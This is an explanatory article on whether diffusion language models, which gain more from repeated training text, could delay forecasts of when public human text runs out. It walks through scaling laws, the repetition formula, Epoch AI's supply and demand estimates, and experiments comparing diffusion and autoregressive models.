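# Diffusion language models and forecasts of when public human text runs out

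## Repeated text and the two ways of training a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all the large ones in use are autoregressive, meaning they are trained to predict each word from the words before it. A diffusion language model is instead trained to restore words that have been hidden at random. Both kinds learn mostly from text that people have written and published, which is in finite supply. According to forecasts made in 2024, language models would use up the useful part of that text some time between 2026 and 2032. In 2025, two research groups reported that diffusion models gain more than autoregressive ones from repeated passes over the same text, which might delay the shortage.

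Answering that requires an estimate of how much fresh text repeated text can replace. The usual estimate comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues. Their formula is short, but understanding it requires some terminology and an older result about why developers wanted so much text.

### Tokens, epochs and loss

Language models process text as tokens, strings of characters that average about 0.8 of an English word. The number of unique tokens, U, is the size of the training set in tokens before any of it is repeated. Every occurrence counts, so a token that appears a thousand times in the set adds a thousand to U. An epoch is one full pass over the set, so a model trained for E epochs processes D = U × E tokens.

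For each token it predicts, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over many predictions. A correct token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Researchers care most about validation loss, which is the same average on text kept out of training. Lower is better. They sometimes report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of this loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

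When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, its loss on that text keeps falling with each epoch, because it can partly memorise the text. Its validation loss levels off and may then rise as the model overfits. Regularisation methods limit overfitting, and include weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's weights during training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Their strength is left to the developer and has large effects. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that the best weight decay for training on a small fixed set of text was 30 times the usual setting.

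Validation loss is an imperfect measure of what people want from a model. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that validation loss could rise during training on repeated text without a matching fall in benchmark scores. Most evidence on repetition still uses loss, because it changes smoothly enough to fit formulas to.

### Why more compute has meant more text

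Until a few years ago, most large language models went through their training text once. A finding about how to use a given amount of computing power drove the demand for text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice as many parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) should be trained on twice as many tokens.

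Behind this is a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that Hoffmann's group built to test it. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to runs on C4, a large collection of web text, and got

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the terms, 1.87 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The N term is the cost of too small a model and the D term the cost of too little text.

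Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. A fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, so a bigger model must train on less text. With equal exponents, the best split makes the two shrinking terms equal, which gives D/N = (1488/521)^(1/0.353), or about 20 tokens per parameter. This expression doesn't include compute, so the ratio stays nearly constant from small budgets to large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result in more general form. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes each of the two terms about 0.08. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times its size trained on a quarter of the text with about the same compute.

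At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND implies that the text requirement grows as the square root of compute. A compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which better text lowered the best ratio. In practice, however, developers have mostly used higher ratios. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how they deliberately overtrain small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. This increases the demand for text.

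### The two objectives on one sentence

Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", and suppose that each word is one token.

An autoregressive model predicts "The" from a blank start, "ferry" from "The", "leaves" from "The ferry", and so on to the end. Its loss on the sentence is the sum of the five costs:

loss = − Σ log p(word | all the words before it)

A masked diffusion model, the commonest kind of diffusion language model, works from a damaged copy. The training program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then hides each word with probability t. The model predicts the hidden words from all the visible ones, including those to the right, and the program divides the summed cost by t:

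loss = − average over t and over masks of (1/t) × Σ log p(hidden word | all the visible words)

Three passes over the sentence might go like this, with a box for each hidden word.

| Pass | Autoregressive model predicts | Masked diffusion model is given | It restores | Weight 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five words, each from the words before it | The ▢ leaves at ▢ (t = 0.4) | ferry, noon | 2.5 |
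| 2 | the same five, from the same contexts | ▢ ▢ ▢ at ▢ (t = 0.8) | The, ferry, leaves, noon | 1.25 |
| 3 | the same five, from the same contexts | The ferry leaves ▢ noon (t = 0.2) | at | 5 |

The weight 1/t corrects for the number of hidden words. At a masking rate t of 0.2, the program hides one word in five on average, and at 0.8 it hides four in five. Without the weight, heavily masked copies would dominate the sum because they contribute more words to it. Dividing by t turns each partial sum into an estimate for the whole sentence.

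*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) compares the exercise to the training of BERT, an older model that also filled in hidden words. Unlike BERT, a diffusion model is trained with a random masking rate. Because it learns to fill in text with any share of the words hidden, it can start from a fully masked sequence, fill in a few words, and repeat until the text is complete.

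The middle rows of the table show why repetition is of interest. On its second pass, the autoregressive model gets exactly the same five prediction tasks, while the diffusion model gets new ones. A five-word sentence has 2^5 = 32 possible patterns of hidden and visible words but only five left-to-right contexts, and Ni and colleagues point out that for a sequence of length L the comparison is 2^L to L. They add the important qualification that not every pattern teaches something distinct, since many of the 32 differ by a word that hardly matters. Another drawback is that the masking rate averages one half, so a single pass tests the diffusion model on only about half of the tokens, whereas an autoregressive model learns from all of them on every pass.

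### An exact loss and an upper bound

When researchers compare the validation losses of the two kinds of model, they are comparing slightly different quantities.

The autoregressive loss on a sentence is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each word given the words before it. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sentence, so the loss is exactly the negative logarithm of that probability. One run of the network is enough to compute it.

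A masked diffusion model can reveal the words of a text in any order. It could produce the ferry sentence by revealing "noon" first and "The" last, for example. If it reveals one word at a time, there are 120 possible orders, and each gives the sentence a somewhat different probability. Training on random masks is equivalent to training on all those orders with equal weight, a result that *Set Diffusion* (2026) extends to unequal weights. The true probability of the sentence is the average of its probabilities over all the orders. Longer texts have far too many orders to add up, so the training loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

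Those two averages differ. Suppose there were only two orders, one giving the sentence a probability of 0.20 and the other 0.05. The average probability is 0.125, for a true loss of 2.08, but the average of the two separate losses, 1.61 and 3.00, is 2.30. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is never below the true loss for any set of orders, so the reported diffusion loss is an upper bound.

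*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute perplexity exactly, and so how far the usual bound overstates it. In practice, diffusion models reveal words by a fixed rule, such as filling in the blanks they are most confident about, rather than in random order. A fixed rule leaves one order per sentence, so the sum over orders reduces to a single term. On held-out web text, one masked diffusion model had a perplexity of at most 22.98 by the usual bound and exactly 21.86 by the new method, which closes about a fifth of the gap to a matched autoregressive model at 17.54. The exact calculation also lowers the often-quoted estimate of how much more compute diffusion needs to reach the same loss on text used once, from a factor of 16 to a factor of 9.

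The usual comparison is slightly biased against diffusion models. If a diffusion model has the lower validation loss, its real lead is at least as large as the measured one. A slightly higher loss is harder to interpret, because the bias may account for the difference.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues started from a simple assumption. Each time a model processes a token it absorbs some fixed share of what the token has left to teach, so every further pass is worth a constant fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, and a smooth approximation to that series gives their formula for effective data:

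D' = U + U × R × (1 − exp(−(E − 1)/R))

D' is the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much as E epochs over U unique tokens. It replaces D, the number of training tokens, in the Chinchilla law. The repetition constant R (also written R_D*) measures how slowly text loses its value as it is repeated. A fit to 182 training runs of autoregressive models, with 7 million to 9 billion parameters and 1 to 500 epochs, gave an R of 15.4.

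For four epochs with R at 15, the exponent is −3/15 and the bracketed term is 0.18, so D' is U + 2.7 U, or about 3.7 U. The three repeated passes are therefore worth about 2.7 passes over the same amount of new text. The benefit of each additional epoch then falls quickly.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data D' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U |
| 4 | 4 U | 3.7 U |
| 16 | 16 U | 10.5 U |
| 40 | 40 U | 14.9 U |
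| endless | no limit | 16 U |

The last row matters most for the shortage. If the formula holds, repetition can stretch a body of text at most about sixteenfold, however much compute a developer has.

A direct test supports the four-epoch row. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion unique tokens, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5% higher. Differences on a set of 19 language tasks were also insignificant up to about four epochs. The common advice that text can be used four times with almost no loss in performance comes from this work.

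R is the constant of an exponential decay, though it is often called a half-life, including in the original paper and in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025). After R repeats, the next pass is worth 1/e of a fresh one, or 37%. The value of the next pass halves after R × 0.69 repeats, which is a little over ten for R = 15. Treating 15 as a half-life therefore overestimates the value of repetition by almost half.

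In later measurements, repeated text lost value faster than the 2023 formula predicts. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small autoregressive models on both fresh and repeated text and estimated how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With R at 15, the 2023 formula predicts that this drop takes about 25 epochs.

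This is mostly compatible with the four-epoch result, because loss responds weakly to the amount of text once there is a lot of it. Under the loss curve that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the loss in their big test would have risen by just over half a per cent if the three repeats had been worth only three quarters as much as fresh text, which is about the rise they observed. "Nearly as good as fresh" therefore describes the loss accurately but somewhat overstates the value of the repeated tokens. Chai and Xiong also made these measurements on models of at most 361 million parameters, with no weight decay or dropout, and both choices probably make repetition look worse than it would in a careful large run.

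Larger models overfit repeated text sooner. With one billion tokens of unique text, Chai and Xiong found that validation loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text along with model size, the best number of epochs stayed close to 4 on ordinary web text and around 3 on computer code.

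The formula cannot represent overfitting. D' can flatten but never fall, so the predicted loss never rises, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw the actual loss rise in some of their runs. They left those runs out of the fit because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent the problem. Lovelace and colleagues instead added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. On their own repeated-text runs, the 2023 formula explained 58% of the variation in loss, and the formula with the simplest version of the penalty explained 95%.

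All this affects how far R can be trusted, and the argument about diffusion relies heavily on it. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the same formula to masked diffusion models and got an R of about 500. Lovelace and colleagues show that R can vary widely even when the objective stays autoregressive. They refitted the formula to the 2023 runs, with a better baseline and a different selection of runs, and got 24 or 39 depending on whether the fit also discounted surplus parameters. On their own runs, they got 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14 when they raised the weight decay tenfold and changed nothing else.

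## Forecasts of when public human text runs out

The dates 2026 to 2032 come from *Will we run out of data?*, a paper that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published through the research institute Epoch AI in 2022 and rewrote in 2024. In the first version, they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. In a summary of the new version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain why the most likely date moved to 2028. Carefully filtered web pages had proved better for training models than curated collections of books and papers, so they raised their estimate of the amount of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues had also shown that developers could train on the same text several times.

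The forecast estimates the year in which a single training run will use as much text as the whole effective stock, meaning all usable public human text plus an allowance for repetition. It compares a supply that hardly grows with a demand that more than doubles every year. Most of the inputs are simple enough to check by hand.

### How much text the web holds

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of text from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They took 100 words with known frequencies in ordinary web text and looked up how many pages Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied considerably, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

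An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, or about 1,750 tokens per page. Multiplying that by the central estimate of the number of pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation repeatedly draws each input at random from its range, and its median result is 510 trillion.

| Body of text | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
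|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

The forecast uses the middle row. The bottom row comes from a separate calculation, which multiplies the number of internet users by how much each one writes, and it includes text that search engines can't reach, such as most posts on Facebook. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use much of that unreachable text, because training on it would violate users' privacy and rival companies each hold only part of it. They estimate that even a developer who got all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

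New writing doesn't delay the shortage much. Google's index seems to have stayed roughly the same size for a decade even though many new pages appear, possibly because old pages vanish about as fast. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of between 0 and 10% a year.

### From raw text to effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimated from a handful of quality-filtering experiments that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, though this range is more a judgement than a measurement. In one of the experiments, the best model was trained on a tenth of the original crawl.

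They then multiplied the remaining text by 3 to 5 to allow for repeated training. They read the work by Muennighoff and colleagues as showing that repetition could stretch a body of text by at most 3 to 15 times. They cut the upper limit from 15 to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very inefficient run with many epochs, whereas developers typically train for one to four. Under the repetition formula with R set to 15, a factor of 3 takes a little over three epochs and a factor of 5 takes between five and six. Later measurements by Chai and Xiong support the bottom of the range.

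At the geometric midpoint of each range, developers keep 20% of the text, or about 100 trillion unique tokens, and repetition multiplies its value by just under 4. The effective stock is therefore about 400 trillion tokens, which is not far from the raw stock because repetition nearly offsets filtering.

The summary by Villalobos and colleagues puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, but in the paper supply and demand meet at around 400 trillion. The most likely reason is that the figures refer to different years, because 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 365 trillion by 2028 at 5% a year. The summary also gives the gain from repetition as 2 to 5 times, while the paper gives 3 to 5. With the wider range, the same midpoint calculation gives about 320 trillion. The difference is small next to the tenfold interval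 and moves the date by about four months.

The repetition factor is the forecast input most relevant to diffusion models. The forecast already includes repeated training, so a method that makes better use of repeated text would replace the factor of 3 to 5 rather than multiply it. For example, if the new method could get 12 times the value out of a text, the supply would grow about threefold.

Villalobos and colleagues set the cap because they doubted that anyone would pay for the compute needed to stretch text 15 times, though they did not dispute that an ordinary model might do so. This doubt applies equally to a diffusion model that needs dozens of epochs to show its advantage.

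### How fast training sets grow

To estimate demand for training text, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training-set size for about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48). The team took 10 trillion tokens as typical of the largest sets in 2024, although Meta had just used 15 trillion for Llama 3.

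A second projection starts from a forecast of compute and converts it into an amount of text, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The curve stays close to the historical trend until about 2030, then flattens as limits on money, chips and electricity slow the growth of compute. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight.

The median date is 2028. Going from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion is a factor of 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, which takes 4.2 years at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Similar arithmetic roughly reproduces the range of 2026 to 2032. A stock of 100 trillion tokens and the fastest growth rate in its interval give 2026, while a stock of 1,000 trillion and the slowest rate give 2031. Villalobos and colleagues gave the range as an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

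### Overtraining and undertraining

The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain. Overtraining by 5 times means using 5 times as many tokens per parameter. With the same compute, this requires a smaller model and √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Training sets grow by about that much in a year, so the date moves up to 2027. Overtraining by 100 times requires ten times as much text, or 2.6 years of growth, which moves the date up to 2025.

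Villalobos and colleagues estimated how far developers might overtrain by modelling a company that divides its compute between training a model and running it for customers, and wants the largest profit. The most profitable choice depends on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Under one set of assumptions it was close to 20 tokens per parameter, and under others it was 5 times or around 100 times that ratio. They considered overtraining by 5 times reasonable. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by about 11 times and the 8-billion version by close to 100, but overtraining costs more in large models, so developers usually do less of it there.

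At the end of 2025, the largest disclosed training sets were about a tenth the size of the effective stock of public human text. As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, nobody has used a frontier compute budget to overtrain a model by a factor of 100.

Developers short of text can also train ever larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this undertraining could bring gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. It would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and progress would slow for three to six years before levelling off.

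Exhausting the stock therefore wouldn't stop progress at once. Press coverage was starker. Fortune (2024) reported that systems like ChatGPT might soon run out of the text that improves them. The paper, however, concludes that developers will likely get around the shortage through synthetic text, other kinds of data or more efficient training.

### Training sets since the forecast

Two more years of disclosures make it possible to compare the trend with what developers did.

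| Year | Trend from 10 trillion in 2024 (trillion tokens) | Largest disclosed training set (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 18 (Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 24 | 36 (Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 58 | about 30 (MAI-Thinking-1) |
| 2027 | 138 | |
| 2028 | 331 | |

At first developers were ahead of the trend. According to Epoch AI's table of models, in April 2025 Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and Meta used 30 trillion, some of them from images, for Llama 4. The disclosed figures then stopped rising, and no disclosed set from 2026 seems to exceed Qwen3's. Zhipu AI used 23 trillion tokens for GLM 4.5 in August 2025. In 2026 Arcee AI used 17 trillion for Trinity Large, and Lockwood reports that Microsoft's pretraining run for MAI-Thinking-1 processed 30 trillion.

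These totals probably overstate the amount of human text. The mixture prepared by Arcee AI's data supplier may be only about half human writing, because the project generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. Lockwood's figure for MAI-Thinking-1 counts tokens processed, so it would include any repeats.

Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That would put OpenAI well ahead of the trend, but the number seems to have been inferred from compute. The model uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter per token, the listed compute of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to roughly 150 trillion tokens. If OpenAI spent much of that compute on reinforcement learning, the model was trained on far less text than that.

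The larger problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, and smaller developers often don't either. Tramel's tracker of disclosed training data lists the token counts of Mistral Large 2 and Jamba 1.5 Large as "undisclosed". The plateau therefore appears only in data from companies that publish these figures, most of which are not at the frontier.

A lack of text probably doesn't explain the plateau among those companies. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 417* that the startup Essential AI released a dataset of 24 trillion tokens in June 2025 for anyone to use. Microsoft also pretrained on 30 trillion tokens without great difficulty, in 459 hours (about 19 days) on 8,192 chips. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the resulting model as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks, so it seems that a developer can currently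 build a good model without using most of the text available. Good text could still be scarcer than raw totals suggest, and outsiders can't easily see how much each company rejects.

The date depends on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI now estimates that language-model datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, up from 2.4 in the forecast. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, datasets would reach 400 trillion in early 2027 at the higher rate and at the start of 2028 at the lower one. The higher rate is hard to reconcile with recent disclosures, but the latest models in the table date from August 2025. If the largest training set still has 36 trillion tokens at the end of 2026 and growth then resumes at a factor of 2.4 a year, it will reach 400 trillion in late 2029.

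### More compute, but less of it spent on text

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, however, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At a constant number of tokens per parameter, this implies that training sets grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year, close to the forecast's 2.4.

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues expected compute-optimal developers to exhaust the stock of public human text at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in just under three years, which again points to 2028. On compute alone, the forecast still looks about right.

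Developers now spend a growing share of that compute on training with material other than human text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success, so the model writes most of its own training material. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) cites reports that reinforcement learning and other training after the main run on text could soon use as much compute as the main run.

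According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, but OpenAI did not follow it. Its previous large model, GPT-4.5, had been a disappointment, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

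How much this delays the shortage depends on whether the change happens once or continues. If a developer that used all its compute for pretraining now uses half for reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal amount of text falls by a factor of √2, to about 70% of what it was. This is a one-time delay of about five months. If total compute then grows fivefold each year and half still goes to pretraining, demand for text grows as fast as before. A longer delay requires pretraining compute to grow more slowly year after year. GPT-5 is evidence of such a slowdown at one company for one generation, and the flat disclosures of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with it.

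Compute growth could slow too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so the largest training runs can keep growing 5 times a year only by using an ever larger share of the world's chips. They have room to do so for now, since Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. Longer training runs have also contributed, but Epoch AI's research on how long a run can usefully last suggests that they may stop adding to growth after 2027. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, compute-optimal training sets would grow 1.6 times a year. Going from 36 trillion tokens to 400 trillion would then take about five years, compared with under three on the original trend.

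A trend forecast can show which inputs matter most. Demand for text grows so fast that even large errors in the estimated stock move this forecast by only a year or two, while a lasting change in the growth rate can move it by much more. The forecast can't show whether developers will keep behaving as they did. Villalobos and colleagues fitted their trend to years when text was plentiful and almost free, and they made the forecast conditional on that trend continuing. A company that finds text getting scarce, or that gets more from reinforcement learning, has every reason to depart from the trend before its demand reaches the stock. If a secretive company did reach that point, outsiders might not find out until much later.

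### Changes in the supply

The stock of human text may also have changed since 2024. The forecast leaves out AI-generated text, which has since become common on the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Chavda, 2026), reports signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled web pages from July 2026. If a tenth of the stock is no longer human, human text would run out only about six weeks earlier than forecast. But developers who want purely human text have to find and remove those pages, and the share of such pages may well grow.

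Copyright could shrink the supply far more. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) set out to build a training set only from text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. They collected about two trillion tokens, the largest open set of this kind. Alibaba used 18 times as many for Qwen3, so developers limited to such text would have run out years ago.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a follow-up from August 2024, considers a large loss of this sort unlikely. Courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use, individual writers would struggle to prove that a company had used their work, and large publishers could sell licences, as several had already done with OpenAI. It warns that books and reputable news, which may be unusually valuable for training, are most at risk.

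In its follow-up, Epoch AI kept roughly the same estimate of the indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens. With compute growing fourfold each year, it expected developers to use up the text in about five years, or around 2029. The larger change concerned images and video. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had concluded that there was too little of either to prevent a shortage. Two months later, Epoch AI estimated that images and video together would add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. It put the total for all kinds of data at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens.

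The top of that range depends on generous assumptions. In the worked example, the raw stock doubles by 2030 and developers train on it for ten epochs, each counted in full. The resulting tenfold increase from repetition is twice the most that the June forecast allowed. It also isn't clear how much a model learns about language from pictures, and the follow-up acknowledges that research on this is scarce. By 2025, Epoch AI had concluded that data as a whole is unlikely to run out by 2030, although human-written text might.

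## Experiments that train both kinds of model on the same repeated text

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared diffusion and autoregressive models on text that each model processed only once. In those comparisons, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai and colleagues pointed out that earlier researchers had raised compute by increasing model size and fresh text together, so it was unclear whether diffusion models needed more computation or more text. If they mainly need more computation, developers can train them for more passes over the same text, and a shortage of text would matter less.

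Two groups tested this by training both kinds of model for many epochs on the same fixed amount of unique text. Prabhudesai and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, released their results in July 2025 and later published them at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ni (2025), at the National University of Singapore, posted first results with a team in August, and Ni and colleagues released a longer paper in November. The groups worked separately, and Ni criticised the other study's methods in the August post, but both found that the diffusion model overtakes the autoregressive one given enough passes over a small enough body of text. Researchers call the point where this happens the crossover.

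| | Prabhudesai and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 million to 2.5 billion | mostly 1 billion, up to 8 billion |
| Unique tokens | 25, 50 and 100 million, plus one comparison at 500 million | 0.5 to 96 billion |
| Tokens processed | up to 80 billion | 96 billion in the main runs, about 1.5 trillion in the longest |
| Most epochs | 800 | 192 in the main runs, 1,000 in a test of overfitting |
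| Text | C4 web text | filtered web text, Python code and C4 |
| Main measure | validation loss | two multiple-choice benchmarks |

### Lower loss after hundreds of epochs

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind. Both kinds had the same architecture except in what each token could draw on: only earlier tokens in the autoregressive models, and all visible tokens in the diffusion models. With 25, 50 and 100 million unique tokens alike, the autoregressive models were ahead at low compute and the diffusion models at high compute. These are the results for 100 million tokens:

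| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one compute-optimal epoch | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Epochs at best loss | 50 | 500 |
| Compute of the best model (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^20 |

The one-epoch losses mostly show that diffusion models start slowly. At the batch size that Prabhudesai and colleagues used, one pass over 100 million tokens takes only about 190 weight updates. The diffusion model's loss after that pass was 10.65. Guessing uniformly at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model had learned almost nothing.

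The best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55, a perplexity of about 35, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71, a perplexity of about 41. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the true lead is at least this large. The lead also carried over to text from other sources. On a sample of Wikipedia articles from WikiText, the best diffusion model had a loss of 4.50 and the best autoregressive model 4.94. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the difference was only 0.03.

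The diffusion model needed 29 times as much compute for this. Its compute and number of epochs imply a size of about 415 million parameters, compared with about 145 million for the autoregressive model. Training the autoregressive models for longer wouldn't have closed the gap, because their validation loss got worse after about 50 epochs. The diffusion models had their best loss at the largest number of epochs tested, so more training might have improved them further.

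Other researchers have reproduced the ranking. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual settings, they got a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the autoregressive model, but much stronger weight decay brought the two close together. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the two kinds of model on only 50 million tokens of TinyStories. The autoregressive model began to overfit after four to five epochs, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped after six and a half. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single pair of runs and the diffusion model had 32% more parameters.

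### How slowly repeated text loses its value

To measure the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues fixed the training compute and varied how much of the text was unique. One model might train on the whole dataset once, another on half of it twice, and another on a quarter of it four times. As the number of epochs rose, the autoregressive models' validation loss curves diverged, and the models trained on heavily repeated text overfitted. The diffusion models' curves nearly overlapped.

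They then fitted the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to both kinds of model. The repetition constant R came out at 494 for diffusion and 31 for autoregressive models. (The running text of the paper gives slightly different values, 513 and 32.) Putting the two constants into the formula gives the effective data for each kind of model as a multiple of the unique tokens U:

| Epochs | Autoregressive, R = 31 | Masked diffusion, R = 494 |
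|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 U | 4.0 U |
| 16 | 12.9 U | 15.8 U |
| 100 | 31 U | 91 U |
| 500 | 32 U | 315 U |
| endless | 32 U | 495 U |

For a diffusion model, the formula gives 100 epochs on the same text about the same value as 91 passes over fresh text. This is the basis for the finding that diffusion models can train on the same text up to 100 times with almost no loss of value, compared with about four times for autoregressive models. At four epochs, however, the two columns hardly differ, so a developer who repeats text only a few times would gain almost nothing from the larger constant.

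Each column of the table gives amounts of fresh text for the same kind of model, so dividing 494 by 31 doesn't show that diffusion models use text 16 times as efficiently. The 315 U in the table is the amount of fresh text that a diffusion model would need to do as well. Diffusion models learn much less than autoregressive ones from a single pass over fresh text, and a large part of their gain from repetition makes up for this. To compare data efficiency, we would need to know how much text an autoregressive model needs to match a diffusion model, which R doesn't measure.

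The constants are also less certain than three digits suggest. The formula explained 98% of the variation in the diffusion losses but only 76% in the autoregressive ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to overfitting in the autoregressive runs, which the formula cannot represent. Their autoregressive constant is about twice the value of 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found with the same formula and largely the same training settings.

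Prabhudesai and colleagues got the 100-epoch figure by extrapolating curves to larger compute budgets, but Ni and colleagues have more direct evidence that points the same way. They trained 1-billion-parameter diffusion models on 96 billion tokens each. A model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens repeated 192 times did only slightly worse, in validation loss and on two benchmarks, than one trained on 96 billion unique tokens once. Both groups repeated small datasets, however, so their results are weaker evidence about repeating the whole web.

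### Scores on benchmarks

A lower loss is useful only if the model also does better at something people care about. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the models with the lowest validation loss at 100 million unique tokens on nine standard tests of reading, common sense and basic science. To compare results with more text, they also trained a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model on 500 million unique tokens for 130 epochs. The model was still improving when they ran out of compute and stopped. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

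| Test | Random guessing | Autoregressive, 100M | Diffusion, 100M | Autoregressive, 500M | Diffusion, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
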